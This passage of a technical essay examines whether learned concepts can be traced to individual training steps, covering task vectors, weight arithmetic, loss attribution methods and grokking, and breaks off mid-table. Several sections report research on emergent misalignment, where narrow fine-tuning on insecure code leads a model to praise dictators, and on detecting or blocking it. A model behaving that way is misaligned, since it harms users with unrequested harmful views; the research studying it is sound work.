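In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "task vector" for the total weight change from fine-tuning. Adding a task vector to the original model recreates the fine-tuned one, so they also tried subtracting it. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic online comments, then subtracted a scaled copy of the weight change from the original model. The table includes perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

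| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Original minus the task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Original plus a random change of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Trained to predict toxic comments worse | 0.0% | over 10 billion |

Subtracting the weight change made the model less toxic than it was before any fine-tuning and raised its perplexity slightly. The random change had no effect, so the direction of the change mattered, not just its size. Training the model to be worse at predicting toxic comments also removed the toxicity, but only by ruining the model.

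The same method worked on CLIP, a model that classifies images. Subtracting a task vector lowered accuracy on its task from 64.8% to 19.0%, averaged over eight tasks, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Adding the vectors of two tasks produced one model with 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialised models, and adding all eight kept 91.2%. Vectors from different tasks were nearly at right angles to each other, except for related tasks such as reading handwritten digits and reading house numbers.

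These results meet the removal and specificity tests fairly well, but a task is broader than a concept. A task vector for traffic signs includes whatever the model learned about signs, along with the peculiarities of one collection of photographs. Ilharco and colleagues came closer to isolating a concept with analogies. To recognise sketches of lions, they took the vector for dog sketches, added the vector for lion photographs and subtracted the vector for dog photographs. Such analogies raised accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points, about as much as collecting a hundred labelled examples. The gain is small, but it suggests that part of what distinguishes a lion from a dog carries over from photographs to drawings.

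### Isolating a trait with two fine-tunes

Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, isolate a trait more directly. They instruct a model to show the trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and fine-tune a copy on its answers without the instruction. They fine-tune a second copy on answers that show the opposite trait, and subtract:

trait direction = weights trained for the trait − weights trained against it

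Subtracting one fine-tuned copy's weights from the other's cancels the starting weights and much of what both copies learned about the questions and the format. GRADIEND used the same idea with paired gradients, but here each side of the pair is a complete fine-tune.

Adding the sycophancy direction to the weights changed what the model's answers claimed as well as their tone. On questions unlike those used in training, it worked better than adding a steering vector to the activations. Fierro and Roger also fine-tuned a model never to refuse maths problems, then tested it on harmful requests phrased as maths problems. Adding a refusal direction to the weights restored refusals, while steering activations with the same data did not. Mixing refusals into the training data also generalised surprisingly far. Fierro and Roger checked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests, so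 the evidence that weight steering changes only the intended behaviour is weaker than the evidence that it changes that behaviour. In one reader's later comparison, weight steering scored higher than a carefully written prompt but lower than eight methods that steer activations.

Researchers can also use the directions to interpret a weight change. Emergent misalignment is the broad bad behaviour that follows some narrow fine-tuning. For example, a model trained on insecure code may start praising dictators in unrelated conversations. Fierro and Roger computed the cosine similarity between a fine-tuned model's total weight change and a direction for "evil" behaviour. With a few exceptions, they could use this similarity to identify the models trained on data that causes emergent misalignment, without having to find a question that the models answered badly.

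The total change can therefore contain a trait in a form we can read, add and subtract. Whether the first step also contains it depends on how straight a path the weights follow during training.

### How early does the final direction appear?

The best case for a straight path comes from Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*. They analyse full-batch gradient descent, which computes each gradient from the entire dataset. One epoch is then a single step, so the task vector after one epoch is exactly:

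total change = −learning rate × gradient at the starting weights

Their main theorem shows that after one epoch, adding task vectors from separate runs on several tasks gives exactly the same result as training on those tasks jointly. With more epochs, the two results differ by a term proportional to the square of the learning rate.

For a single task, we can see how a path starts to bend by expanding the first k steps. With η for the learning rate, g for the first gradient and H for the Hessian, the matrix of curvatures:

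total change ≈ −ηk g + ½ η² k(k − 1) H g

The first term is the first step made k times longer, and the second is the bend. A small learning rate shrinks the bend, but the bend grows with roughly the square of the number of steps. Similarly, the bound Zhou and colleagues prove for their error term grows with roughly the square of the number of epochs.

They then fine-tuned image models on seven benchmarks. The gradients of the first five epochs all had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the first epoch's gradient, and the first epoch contributed the largest share of the total gradient length. Given these similarities and lengths, the sum of the five gradients must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.87 with the first. Merging models after one epoch also worked about as well as merging fully trained ones.

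However, an epoch in the theorem is a single step, while an epoch of ordinary fine-tuning has many. With 50,000 images and batches of 128, an epoch takes about 390 steps. Those batches cover every image once, so the noise in their gradients would cancel in the epoch's average if the weights hardly moved. The average gradients of two successive epochs could then point in almost the same direction, even if each minibatch gradient had a cosine of only 0.10 with its epoch's average. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover minibatch noise or optimizers such as Adam.

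Other evidence for an early direction has the same limitation. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors saved during fine-tuning quickly approached the final direction, and that the accuracy of merged models levelled off after a few hundred steps. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) offers a theoretical reason, arguing that the average gradient at the starting weights dominates the task vector while the model is still close to them. The proof relates that gradient to the model's outputs by assuming that the loss changes with the output at about the same rate for every example. That assumption becomes less plausible once the model has learned some examples and not others.

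The structure of the total change offers some indirect evidence that it resembles a longer first step. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) argues that task vectors inherit the low rank of gradients. A sum of many low-rank updates can have a high rank if each uses different directions, so a low-rank total suggests that the updates share many directions. They may still mix those directions in different proportions.

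### Curvature turns the total away from the first step

If training continues until it reaches a nearby minimum, we can calculate where it ends up. Suppose the curvature stays constant on the way there. After the weights have moved by Δ, the gradient is:

gradient after moving by Δ ≈ g + HΔ

At the minimum the gradient is zero, which gives the total change:

Δ ≈ −H⁻¹g

The first step, −ηg, points the same way as the total change only if the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, rescales g without turning it, as it would if every direction had the same curvature. H⁻¹ divides each part of the gradient by the curvature in that direction, so directions with high curvature count for less in the total than in the first step. This is why the cosine between the first step and the total was only about 0.20 in the two-weight example.

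In the grocery model, the Hessian has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), and its inverse has rows (2, −2) and (−2, 4). Multiplying the inverse by the negative gradient, (2, 1.5), gives (1, 2), which is exactly the total change. The first step was (+0.2, +0.15), so its cosine with the total change is 0.89.

The first step moved away from the concept of equal prices despite this apparently close agreement. Epochs with a cosine of 0.8 between them can disagree just as much about a particular concept, because 36% of the squared length lies in other directions.

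Curvature also explains why rare concepts can be almost absent from a first step. Suppose 99% of examples teach one concept and 1% teach another, each concept has its own weight, and both weights need to move by 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the first gradient is 99 times as large for the common concept. Once the model has learned that concept, the errors on its examples disappear, and the remaining steps train the rare one. Both weights change by the same amount in total, and the cosine between the total change and the first step is 0.71. Again the cosine is fairly high, although the first step barely changes the rare concept's weight.

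Training often stops before it reaches a minimum. For gradient descent with constant curvature λ along a direction, the movement after T steps is:

movement, in lengths of the first step = (1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵀ) / (ηλ)

In this formula the superscript T is the number of steps. The table shows the result after 1,000 steps.

| Learning rate × curvature | Movement, in lengths of the first step |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 952 |
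| 0.001 | 632 |
| 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 |

In the flattest of these directions, nearly every step adds as much as the first did, while in the steepest the first step makes the entire change. If the first step moved equally far in both, the total change would be almost entirely in the flat direction. A lengthened first step approximates the total change well only in directions where ηλT is well below 1, or where the curvatures are similar.

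A measurement of image models suggests that ordinary fine-tuning falls in between. Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *DisTaC*, fine-tuned CLIP on eight tasks with two learning rates, one ten times the other, for the same number of steps. If every step had repeated the first, the total change would have been ten times as long at the higher rate. It was only five to seven times as long, so the later steps must have become smaller or partly cancelled. Length alone doesn't show how far the direction had turned.

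### When one gradient is enough

One gradient can be enough when the curvature is the same in all directions. Zhang, Liu and Chen (2025), in *One-step full gradient suffices for low-rank fine-tuning, provably and efficiently*, prove this for a linear model that needs a low-rank weight change Δ to fit a new task. The negative gradient at the starting weights, computed on the full dataset, is:

−g = (average of x xᵀ) × Δ

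The average in brackets describes how much the inputs vary and how they are correlated. If every input varies equally and independently, this average is close to the identity matrix, and the gradient is almost exactly the change the model needs. The grocery receipts break this condition because every receipt includes an apple, which makes apples look more underpriced than pears in the first gradient.

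Zhang and colleagues extended the result to a one-layer nonlinear model, under stronger assumptions about the original weights and the size of the change. They also tested it on five language-understanding tasks with T5, a Google language model. A single step along the full gradient clearly improved the original model. It also beat ordinary LoRA training on two of the tasks, judging whether a sentence is grammatical and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. These two tasks have the smallest datasets of the five, which may have put ordinary LoRA at a disadvantage.

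This is the best evidence that one step can achieve most of what fine-tuning achieves. But it concerns the full gradient, not the noisy gradient of one batch. Zhang and colleagues use the step only as a starting point for their method, LoRA-One, which then trains for many more steps. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights scored 6.91 points higher on a test of school mathematics when trained with LoRA-One than with ordinary LoRA.

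In an ordinary LoRA run, the first step is a much worse guide to the total weight change. LoRA adds the product of two small matrices to each weight matrix, and usually starts one at random and the other at zero. The random matrix's gradient is multiplied by the zero matrix, so it is zero, and the first step changes only the other matrix. The resulting weight change is the full gradient projected through the random matrix. For a rank of 16 and a layer 1,536 numbers wide, this change has a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the full gradient.

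Zhang and colleagues prove that, in the linear model, later steps gradually align the random matrix with the leading directions of the first full gradient, while the other matrix stays within those directions throughout. The total LoRA change can therefore resemble the first full gradient much more closely than the first LoRA step does. Even then, the first gradient determines only which directions are available, and later training determines how far the model moves along each.

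### Comparing one gradient with a finished change

In the discussion under Fierro and Roger's post, a reader proposed a direct test, which was to take one output from a model, compute the gradient that training on it would produce, and measure the cosine similarity between that gradient and a known weight direction. If this worked, a trait direction taken from a complete fine-tune could be used to interpret single gradients.

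Another participant thought the idea was worth trying but doubted it would work, because gradients from one example or one step may be too noisy. They also pointed out that one large step often fails where several small ones succeed, even when every step uses the same batch. Overshooting in steep directions can explain this, but batch noise can't.

The same participant ran a small experiment with LoRA on a Qwen model of about a billion weights, comparing the weights after different numbers of steps on one batch. The participant used SGD and Lion, an optimizer that moves every weight by the same amount. The cosine similarities were lower than the participant had expected, but high for matrices of 24,576 or 6,144 numbers, where two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.006 or 0.013, respectively. Similarities can be far above that level and still far from 1, so the result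 fits a path that keeps some of its early direction while turning.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compared the first step with later behaviour in a Qwen model of 14 billion weights. Nadaf measured how much more likely the model was to give a misaligned answer than an aligned one on prompts unrelated to the training data. Nadaf used the first Adam step on insecure code to predict how this preference would change for each of 75 groups of prompts, then fine-tuned the model and measured the actual changes.

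The predictions had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual changes, even after 375 steps. But the predicted effect was nearly the same size at step 20 as at step 375, and it would have kept growing if training had only lengthened the first step. Most of the movement that the first step could predict had happened by step 20.

The predictions were also not specific to misalignment. A first step on the same insecure code, presented as teaching material about security, gave almost the same pattern across prompts, with a correlation of 0.99. A first step on harmless chat pushed the model towards the misaligned answers slightly more than one on insecure code did. Nadaf concludes that the first step mostly predicts which prompts have answers that are easy to change. The effects of the two presentations differed consistently, by about 7% of the effect they shared, so the first step did contain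 some information about intent.

The first step on insecure code was five to seven times more aligned with this preference than the total weight changes of three models that had become broadly misaligned. Curvature may be part of the reason, because movement in high-curvature directions stops growing early, and Nadaf found that the weight directions associated with the misaligned persona had about seven times the curvature of random ones. But those three models were trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, so the comparison mixes the effects of longer training and different data.

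Nadaf also tried to block the persona during fine-tuning. Deleting its directions from the model's activations at every step reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. Applying the same deletion to the weight gradients had no effect, with 26.6% of answers misaligned, compared with 26.7% without it. This counts against a simple version of the recurring-direction view, in which removing one known direction from every update is enough to block the persona. Other changes to the weights can probably produce the same activations. Three attempts to edit the disposition out of the finished weights also failed, so subtracting a direction doesn't work for every trait.

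### Fixed features and changing features

Fierro and Roger suggest that weight arithmetic works because fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the model responds almost linearly to the change. Yoshida and colleagues use the same linear approximation, which also underlies the theorem on subliminal learning. When the approximation holds throughout training, the features that the model uses stay fixed and training only changes how much each one counts. This explains why researchers can add task vectors together, but the weights' path can still bend, as it does in the grocery model, which is exactly linear.

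The bend appears because the errors on different examples shrink at different rates. In the grocery model, the first step added 0.05 times the apple receipt and 0.15 times the mixed receipt, while the total change is −1 times the apple receipt plus 2 times the mixed one. So an example can push the weights one way in the first step and the opposite way over the whole run, even though its features never change.

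If features stay fixed during training, a concept can be a component that the initial gradients of many examples share. *Multimodal View Training* divides each gradient into a content direction, which stays the same when a question is reworded, and a surface direction, which depends on the wording or format. Suppose the two are equally strong and the surface directions of different versions are unrelated. The content direction then provides half of the improvement when training on one version of a question, two thirds with two versions, and three quarters with three. In this symmetrical case, the first full-batch step already mixes content and surface directions in the same proportions as the total weight change, so a longer first step would be enough to reproduce it. *Multimodal View Training* notes that the fixed-feature approximation is local and can fail as the weights move further from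 the start.

Some fine-tuning does seem to change the features. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared a model's activations before and after training, both directly and with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. The cosine similarity between the activations stayed above 0.96, but the similarity between the feature lists fell. In a late layer of a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it was 0.74 after 400 steps and 0.56 after 2,000.

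The second comparison may exaggerate the change. A sparse autoencoder switches features on and off, so a small shift in the activations can greatly change the list of active features, and this autoencoder learned its features from the original model. The first comparison probably understates the change, because activations tend to share a large component that keeps their cosine high whatever the model learns. Even so, the steady decline between steps 400 and 2,000 is hard to explain if everything was determined at the start of training.

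The first step is also a poor guide when the data changes. *ACLArena* (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight Qwen model with reinforcement learning on mathematics first and then on other domains. The weight change from the mathematics stage had a cosine of about 0.08 with the total change after the later stages. The paper describes the early direction as almost entirely rotated away, but it also reports that the changes from each stage were nearly at right angles to one another, and adding changes at right angles doesn't remove any of them. A cosine of 0.08 is roughly what we would expect if the mathematics change were still fully present and the total were about ten times as long as it.

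A longer first step is therefore most likely to approximate the total weight change in a short fine-tune on one dataset, when the first gradient comes from all the data and the concept is common in it. It is least likely to do so in pretraining. In Im and colleagues' theory of training on natural text, the first step leaves the attention weights unchanged to leading order, so lengthening it would leave them unchanged to that order too.

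## Can the total weight change be divided among the steps that made it?

A longer first step is a poor substitute for a full training run, but we can still try to divide the result among the steps. The updates add up to the total weight change by definition. To measure what each update contributed to a concept, though, we need to divide a change in behaviour, such as the fall in loss on certain examples or the shift in a single prediction.

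For a small step, calculus gives an estimate:

change in loss ≈ gradient × update, added up over all the weights

The loss can be measured on any text, including text the model never trained on. Adding the estimates for all the steps gives roughly the total change in that loss. Each product belongs to one weight at one step, so we can add them up by step or by weight. With SGD, every update is a sum of contributions from the examples in the batch, so we can divide the change in loss among examples too.

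### Three steps by hand

Suppose the grocery model trains on one receipt at a time with a learning rate of 0.5, again starting from prices of 1 and 0. It trains on the mixed receipt (one apple and one pear for 4), then the apple receipt, then the mixed receipt again. We want to know how much each step contributed to learning the price of a pear. To measure this, we divide up the change in the loss on a single pear, which is half the squared error and falls from 2 to about 0.07.

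| Step | Receipt | Prices after the step (apple, pear) | Estimated change in pear loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mixed | 2.5, 1.5 | −3 | −1.875 |
| 2 | Apple | 2.25, 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Mixed | 2.375, 1.625 | −0.063 | −0.055 |

In step 1, the pear weight has a gradient of −2 and moves by 1.5, so the estimate is −3, which is more than the entire loss. It is too large because the gradient shrinks to −0.5 as the price rises. Multiplying the move by the average gradient, −1.25, gives the correct −1.875. With this correction, step 1 gets 97% of the credit and the apple receipt gets none.

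### Which weights helped?

In *LCA*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) used this kind of accounting, which they called Loss Change Allocation, to divide the fall in loss among a network's weights. At every step, they multiplied each weight's movement by its gradient on the whole training set. To correct for curvature, they averaged the gradients at the start, middle and end of the step, counting the middle one four times. They split steps further where necessary, until the total error was below 1%.

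In small image classifiers, only 50% to 58% of the weights that affected the loss at a typical step helped reduce it, and the rest increased it. Most weights helped about half the time, so no fixed group did most of the helping. In the ResNet-20 network, a weight reversed direction once every 6.7 steps on average.

Over ten full training runs taken together, the first and last layers of ResNet-20 increased the loss. Lan and colleagues tested this by freezing each layer at its random starting values. Freezing the last layer improved training, as its score suggested, but freezing the first layer did not, because neighbouring layers then reduced the loss by less. So a layer's updates can increase the loss over a whole run even if training without them would go no better.

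The total change in loss is the same for any path between the starting and final weights, but how much of it is credited to each weight depends on the path. Suppose the loss is 1 − uv and training moves both u and v from 0 to 1. If u moves first, the loss doesn't change until v moves, so v gets all the credit. If v moves first, u gets it all. If they move together, each gets half. So when a concept needs two components, the credit each one gets depends on the order in which they were learned.

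### Which examples helped?

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, divided the change in loss among training examples. Their method, TracIn, adds up an example's contributions from every step that used it:

credit = sum of learning rate × (gradient on the training example · gradient on the test example)

The dot stands for the inner product. A positive credit means training on the example lowered the loss on the test example. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), the simplest version of the theory assumes plain SGD with one example per step, which is far too slow for real training. With larger batches, researchers need each example's own gradient to separate the helpful examples from the harmful ones.

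TracIn usually uses a few saved checkpoints instead of every step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that this can reduce its accuracy. In the grocery example, if TracIn used only a checkpoint saved after step 1, it would give the mixed receipt no credit, even though training on that receipt had just raised the pear price by 1.5. The model already predicts the receipt correctly at that checkpoint, so the receipt's gradient is zero.

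Pedro Domingos applied the same idea to predictions in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). A kernel machine makes predictions by measuring how similar a new input is to each training example:

prediction for x ≈ starting prediction + a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + …

Here K is the path kernel, which measures how similarly the weights affect the outputs for the two inputs and adds up this similarity along the whole path of training. Two inputs count as similar if changing the weights to alter one output would also have altered the other. Each coefficient a is an average of how strongly the loss pushed on that training example's output. The average counts moments when the two inputs were similar more heavily, so it also depends on x. The theorem assumes plain gradient descent with extremely small steps.

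### An exact division for AdamW

*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) extended an exact version of the path kernel to AdamW, including its momentum and weight decay. The formula divides a prediction by step, weight and training example at once, with a separate term for weight decay. To account for curvature, it averages the prediction's gradient along the straight line between the weights before and after each step.

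In practice, the average requires many points along each line. With 100 points per step, the sums reproduced every classification made by three small networks. With 10 points, they reproduced only 74.8% of the classifications made by a transformer trained on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113).

Eichin and colleagues followed that transformer through grokking, a delayed jump in accuracy on new examples. The output layer had the most influence while the model memorised its training data. The middle layers then gained influence, and finally the input and output layers adapted to them. To test this account, the researchers copied the trained attention layer and the first layer after it into a new model whose other weights were random. The new model generalised within 200 steps, without the usual period of memorisation. This result is much better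 evidence than the influence scores alone that the middle layers contained the reusable part of the solution.

They also applied the method to EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion weights. Feed-forward layers accounted for most of the improvement until around step 60,000, after which attention layers became more important. But the researchers had only 37 checkpoints, so they simulated one new update at each and divided its effect. The analysis therefore samples training at 37 points and doesn't divide the total weight change.

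An exact sum also doesn't guarantee that each share is a good estimate of an example's effect. Adam divides every example's gradient by a running estimate of gradient size that depends on other examples, and the formula treats that estimate as given. When Eichin and colleagues used their scores to predict the effect of changing the training data, neither their scores nor TracIn's did well, and the two performed about the same. They caution that ExPLAIND was not designed to provide causal explanations.

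### Finding "carrying" in the loss

None of these methods groups the changes into concepts. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026) tried to do this in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, using Projection-Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA). They divided each example's loss among directions that combine many weights, then looked for examples whose loss changed at the same time along the same direction.

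First, POLCA builds a list of directions. At the first of a series of checkpoints, it finds the direction in which the training loss has the highest curvature. At each later checkpoint, it adds the direction of highest curvature among those at right angles to the directions already on the list. Since training often oscillates along high-curvature directions without lasting progress, POLCA discards any direction along which the average loss rose over training.

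For every remaining direction b, it calculates each example's change in loss between successive checkpoints:

change along b ≈ (example's gradient along b) × (movement along b) + ½ × (curvature along b) × (movement along b)²

Computing the curvature for every example would take too long, so POLCA estimates it from the curvature of the whole dataset. Adding up the changes in loss gives a curve for each example and direction. For each direction, POLCA drops the examples whose loss rose and groups the rest by the shape of their curves. An example can belong to different groups along different directions, as it should if it requires several skills.

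The researchers tested this on a transformer with about 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. They tracked 5,000 digits from the answers to 1,250 sums. In 907 + 526 = 1433, for instance, the tens digit is 3 because of the 1 carried from 7 + 6. Grouping the digits by their ordinary loss curves largely separated them by position, such as hundreds or tens, but didn't reveal carrying.

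The table shows the highest share of carries in any group. It also gives the share of groups with a "hidden breakthrough", meaning their loss changed most abruptly after step 1,000, when the overall loss curve was already flat.

| Curves used for grouping | Highest share of carries | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Loss change along single weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
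| POLCA with random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| POLCA without the curvature term | 94.8% | 30.7% |
| POLCA | 97.3% | 35.5% |

If the added digits are random, about 47% of the tens and hundreds digits in the answers involve a carry, so the groups based on ordinary loss were hardly better than chance. The best POLCA group was almost entirely carries and contained about 74% of all carries, excluding digits that the grouping algorithm marked as outliers.

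The comparison somewhat favours POLCA because it takes POLCA's best group from dozens of directions, while ordinary loss gives only one set of groups. But even the third-best direction produced a group with 90% carries, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky direction.

The result for random directions makes it harder to say that carrying is located in the directions POLCA found. Fifty random directions would typically contain about 0.0005% of the squared length of this model's total weight change. They can't contain much of what the model learned about carrying, yet they were enough to produce a group with 90% carries. A direction can therefore help us recognise examples that share a concept even if the model doesn't store the concept there. The curvature directions were much better at finding late breakthroughs, which suggests that they follow something more specific. A removal test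 would be to block one of the curvature directions during training and see whether the model still learned to carry.

### Grammar in Wikipedia

Kangaslahti and colleagues also trained a model with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia and followed its loss on 12,600 tokens. They began with 30 directions and discarded 4 because the average loss rose along them. Twenty-two of the remaining 26 produced at least one group with a simple grammatical description.

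The researchers found these descriptions with a program that labelled each token and the three before it by part of speech. A group qualified if one or two labels at some position covered at least 70% of its members. The researchers then refined the descriptions by hand. One group contained commas after a parenthetical phrase, and another contained the word "of". Grouping by ordinary loss produced only groups of padding tokens and continuations of nouns.

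Along one direction, the loss on appositives (phrases that rename a noun, such as "my neighbour, *a retired pilot*") rose when the loss on other phrases that follow a comma fell, and vice versa. This resembles the opposing signals that Rosenfeld and Risteski found in images, although here the decreases in loss were generally larger than the increases.

The English result is weaker than the addition result because nobody knew in advance which concepts to expect. A rule that allows two parts of speech is also fairly easy to satisfy, and the paper doesn't report how often groups from random directions would satisfy it on Wikipedia. Still, the groups are more varied than those from ordinary loss, and many of their changes occurred while the ordinary loss curve was smooth.

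### Tracing a feature to parts of the gradient

Language models often represent information that doesn't help with the next token. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, traced such features to different parts of the training signal. For any position in a text, they split the gradient into three parts:

- The direct part comes from predicting the next token at that position.
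- The pre-cached part comes from later predictions that use information from that position.
- The shared part comes from computations elsewhere in the text that use the same weights.

They defined a feature as a direction in the finished model's activations. They then retrained the model with the same random seed and data order and measured how much each part of every update moved the feature towards its final value. Adding up these effects over the run gave each part a share of the credit. The calculation needs the finished model first, because the feature's final value determines which earlier movements count as progress.

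This was tested on a model trained to predict legal moves in Othello. At any moment, only some squares affect which moves are legal. The direct part clearly helped the model represent those squares, but its effect on the irrelevant ones was indistinguishable from zero. The other two parts did help with the irrelevant squares, which explains why the model represented them at all, though less accurately.

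In a small model trained on children's stories, the direct part contributed much more to grammatical features than the pre-cached part. Blocking the pre-cached part throughout training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29 but left nearly all the grammatical features as easy to read as before. This result was consistent with the division of credit, but the test removed one kind of signal from every step, so it doesn't show that any single step was important.

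### What happens if we skip a step?

The credit for a step describes what changed while the step was happening. We could instead skip it, continue training on the same later batches and compare the final models. In the grocery example, these two approaches give very different answers:

| Step | Receipt | Rise in pear price during the step | Fall in final pear price if we skip the step |
|---|---|---|---|
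| 1 | Mixed | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| 2 | Apple | 0 | 0.125 |
| 3 | Mixed | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Total | | 1.625 | 0.625 |

Step 2 changes only the apple price, so it receives no credit for pears. But lowering the apple price makes the mixed bill too low again, so step 3 raises both prices. Without step 2, step 3 would do nothing. Step 1 receives most of the credit, but skipping it would change the final pear price by less than that credit, because step 3 would make up much of the difference. If the apple receipt were never used in training, the pear price would stay at 1.5 no matter how long training lasted.

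The order of the receipts matters too. If the apple receipt comes first, it raises the apple price by 0.5 instead of lowering it by 0.25. After the two mixed receipts, the pear price is 1.25 instead of 1.625.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, estimate the effect of removing an example from one step without rerunning the training. For SGD, they follow the example's contribution through all the later steps:

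surviving contribution ≈ (I − ηH) for every later step, multiplied together × original contribution

H is the Hessian for the later batch, η is the learning rate, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a contribution unchanged. In the grocery example, this calculation turns step 2's update of (−0.25, 0) into (−0.125, +0.125), which is exactly its effect on the final prices.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to a Pythia model with 410 million weights. Examples had a large influence very briefly at the start and again towards the end, with a long period of low influence in between. In a separate experiment, they selected better training batches only during the two high-influence periods, which together made up less than half the run. This worked about as well as selecting batches throughout.

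They also point out that an early text about quantum computing has less influence if many similar texts follow it. In the extreme case, where a concept appears in nearly every batch, skipping any one step may make almost no difference, even though skipping all of them would prevent the model from learning the concept.

These estimates become unreliable over long stretches of training and at high learning rates. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* compared them with retraining, using a version of the formula adapted to AdamW. In its digit-classification experiments, the estimates ranked examples almost perfectly when only a few steps remained, but errors built up with more steps. For a small digit classifier, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001 but only 0.09 at 0.001. For a Llama model with a billion weights, it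 fell from 0.67 to 0.28 when the learning rate was twelve times as high.

Reinforcement learning adds another complication because the model helps generate its own future data, so skipping a step can change the later batches as well as the model's response to them. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) analyses this problem.

### An example can help first and hurt later

In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) tracked the influence of one example on another throughout training. Their small network learned the properties of eight living things. It first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally individual species such as dogs and cats.

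Training on "dog" at first helped the network learn "sparrow", because both are animals. Once the network began to separate mammals from birds, the same example worsened its predictions for "sparrow". To check that the timing mattered, Lee and colleagues removed "dog" for 100 passes through the data at different points in training. The removal was most harmful for "cat" around pass 3,000 and most helpful around pass 6,000, as their influence measure had predicted.

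They found a similar reversal in Pythia language models. Very early in training, learning to predict opening delimiters, such as brackets, helped the model predict closing ones, and vice versa, presumably because it was learning what they had in common. The influence then became negative as the model learned to tell them apart. For these models, they measured how the losses on different tokens varied together at nearby weights, and didn't test the reversal by retraining.

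If a training example helps at one stage and hurts by the same amount at another, its total credit is zero. Lee and colleagues warn that methods such as TracIn may hide an example's importance in this way. The total can still accurately measure the example's overall effect on the loss, but it doesn't show, for instance, that the example first helped the model form a broad category and later interfered with a narrower one.

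### Does feedback make learning opaque?

Stein and Raidl argue that such difficulties are built into how neural networks learn, because every update changes later gradients. They compare this feedback loop to predators and prey, where each successful hunt leaves fewer prey for later hunts. Such feedback obscures the order of cause and effect and often rules out a simple formula for how the individual parts behave.

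Stein and Raidl argue that access to the code doesn't solve the problem. Researchers can observe every update, but still have no manageable theory of how the individual weights of a realistic network develop. They therefore have to run experiments and generalise from the results, with the usual risks of statistical inference. Since removing the feedback would change how networks learn, Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity may be impossible to eliminate.

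One reply is that full access allows experiments that are impossible in most complex systems. Researchers can restart training from a checkpoint, skip one update, and keep every later batch the same. This measures what that step changed, even though later updates depend on earlier ones. Because of that dependence, the result is specific to that run, and the effects of skipping different steps need not add up to the total weight change.

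Feedback also doesn't rule out a simpler description at a larger scale. Stein and Raidl note that equations can describe how predator and prey populations rise and fall, even when no formula describes the individual animals, and suggest looking for a similar level of description in machine learning. Cohen and colleagues' central flow is one attempt, since it predicts the weights' average path without predicting each oscillation.

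## When a concept appears suddenly, did one step put it there?

POLCA found abrupt changes in particular skills while the overall loss curve was flat. Other sudden improvements are easy to see. A network can perform at chance for thousands of steps and then get nearly everything right within a short stretch of training. This seems to support locating the concept in the few steps around the jump.

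### Memorising first, generalising later

A clear example is grokking, the late jump from memorising to generalising that Eichin and colleagues followed with ExPLAIND. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues had studied it on the same task, which is to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Every step used all the training pairs, so the gradients had no minibatch noise. The network soon answered every training pair correctly, but it took about 10,000 steps to generalise.

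Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and combines the angles, so that going past 113 leads back to the start. The score for a possible answer c is approximately:

score ≈ sum over k of α_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right remainder. With only one value of k, the highest-scoring wrong answers would reach 0.998. The network used five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and each gives near-maximum cosines to different wrong answers, so the right answer stands out.

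These five frequencies correspond to ten directions in the activity of the network's neurons. Keeping only those directions halved the loss. Deleting them raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 for random guessing.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it at earlier checkpoints. They used two progress measures to track learning that test accuracy doesn't yet show. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the output, so it falls as the general solution improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network relies less on memorisation.

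| Steps | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
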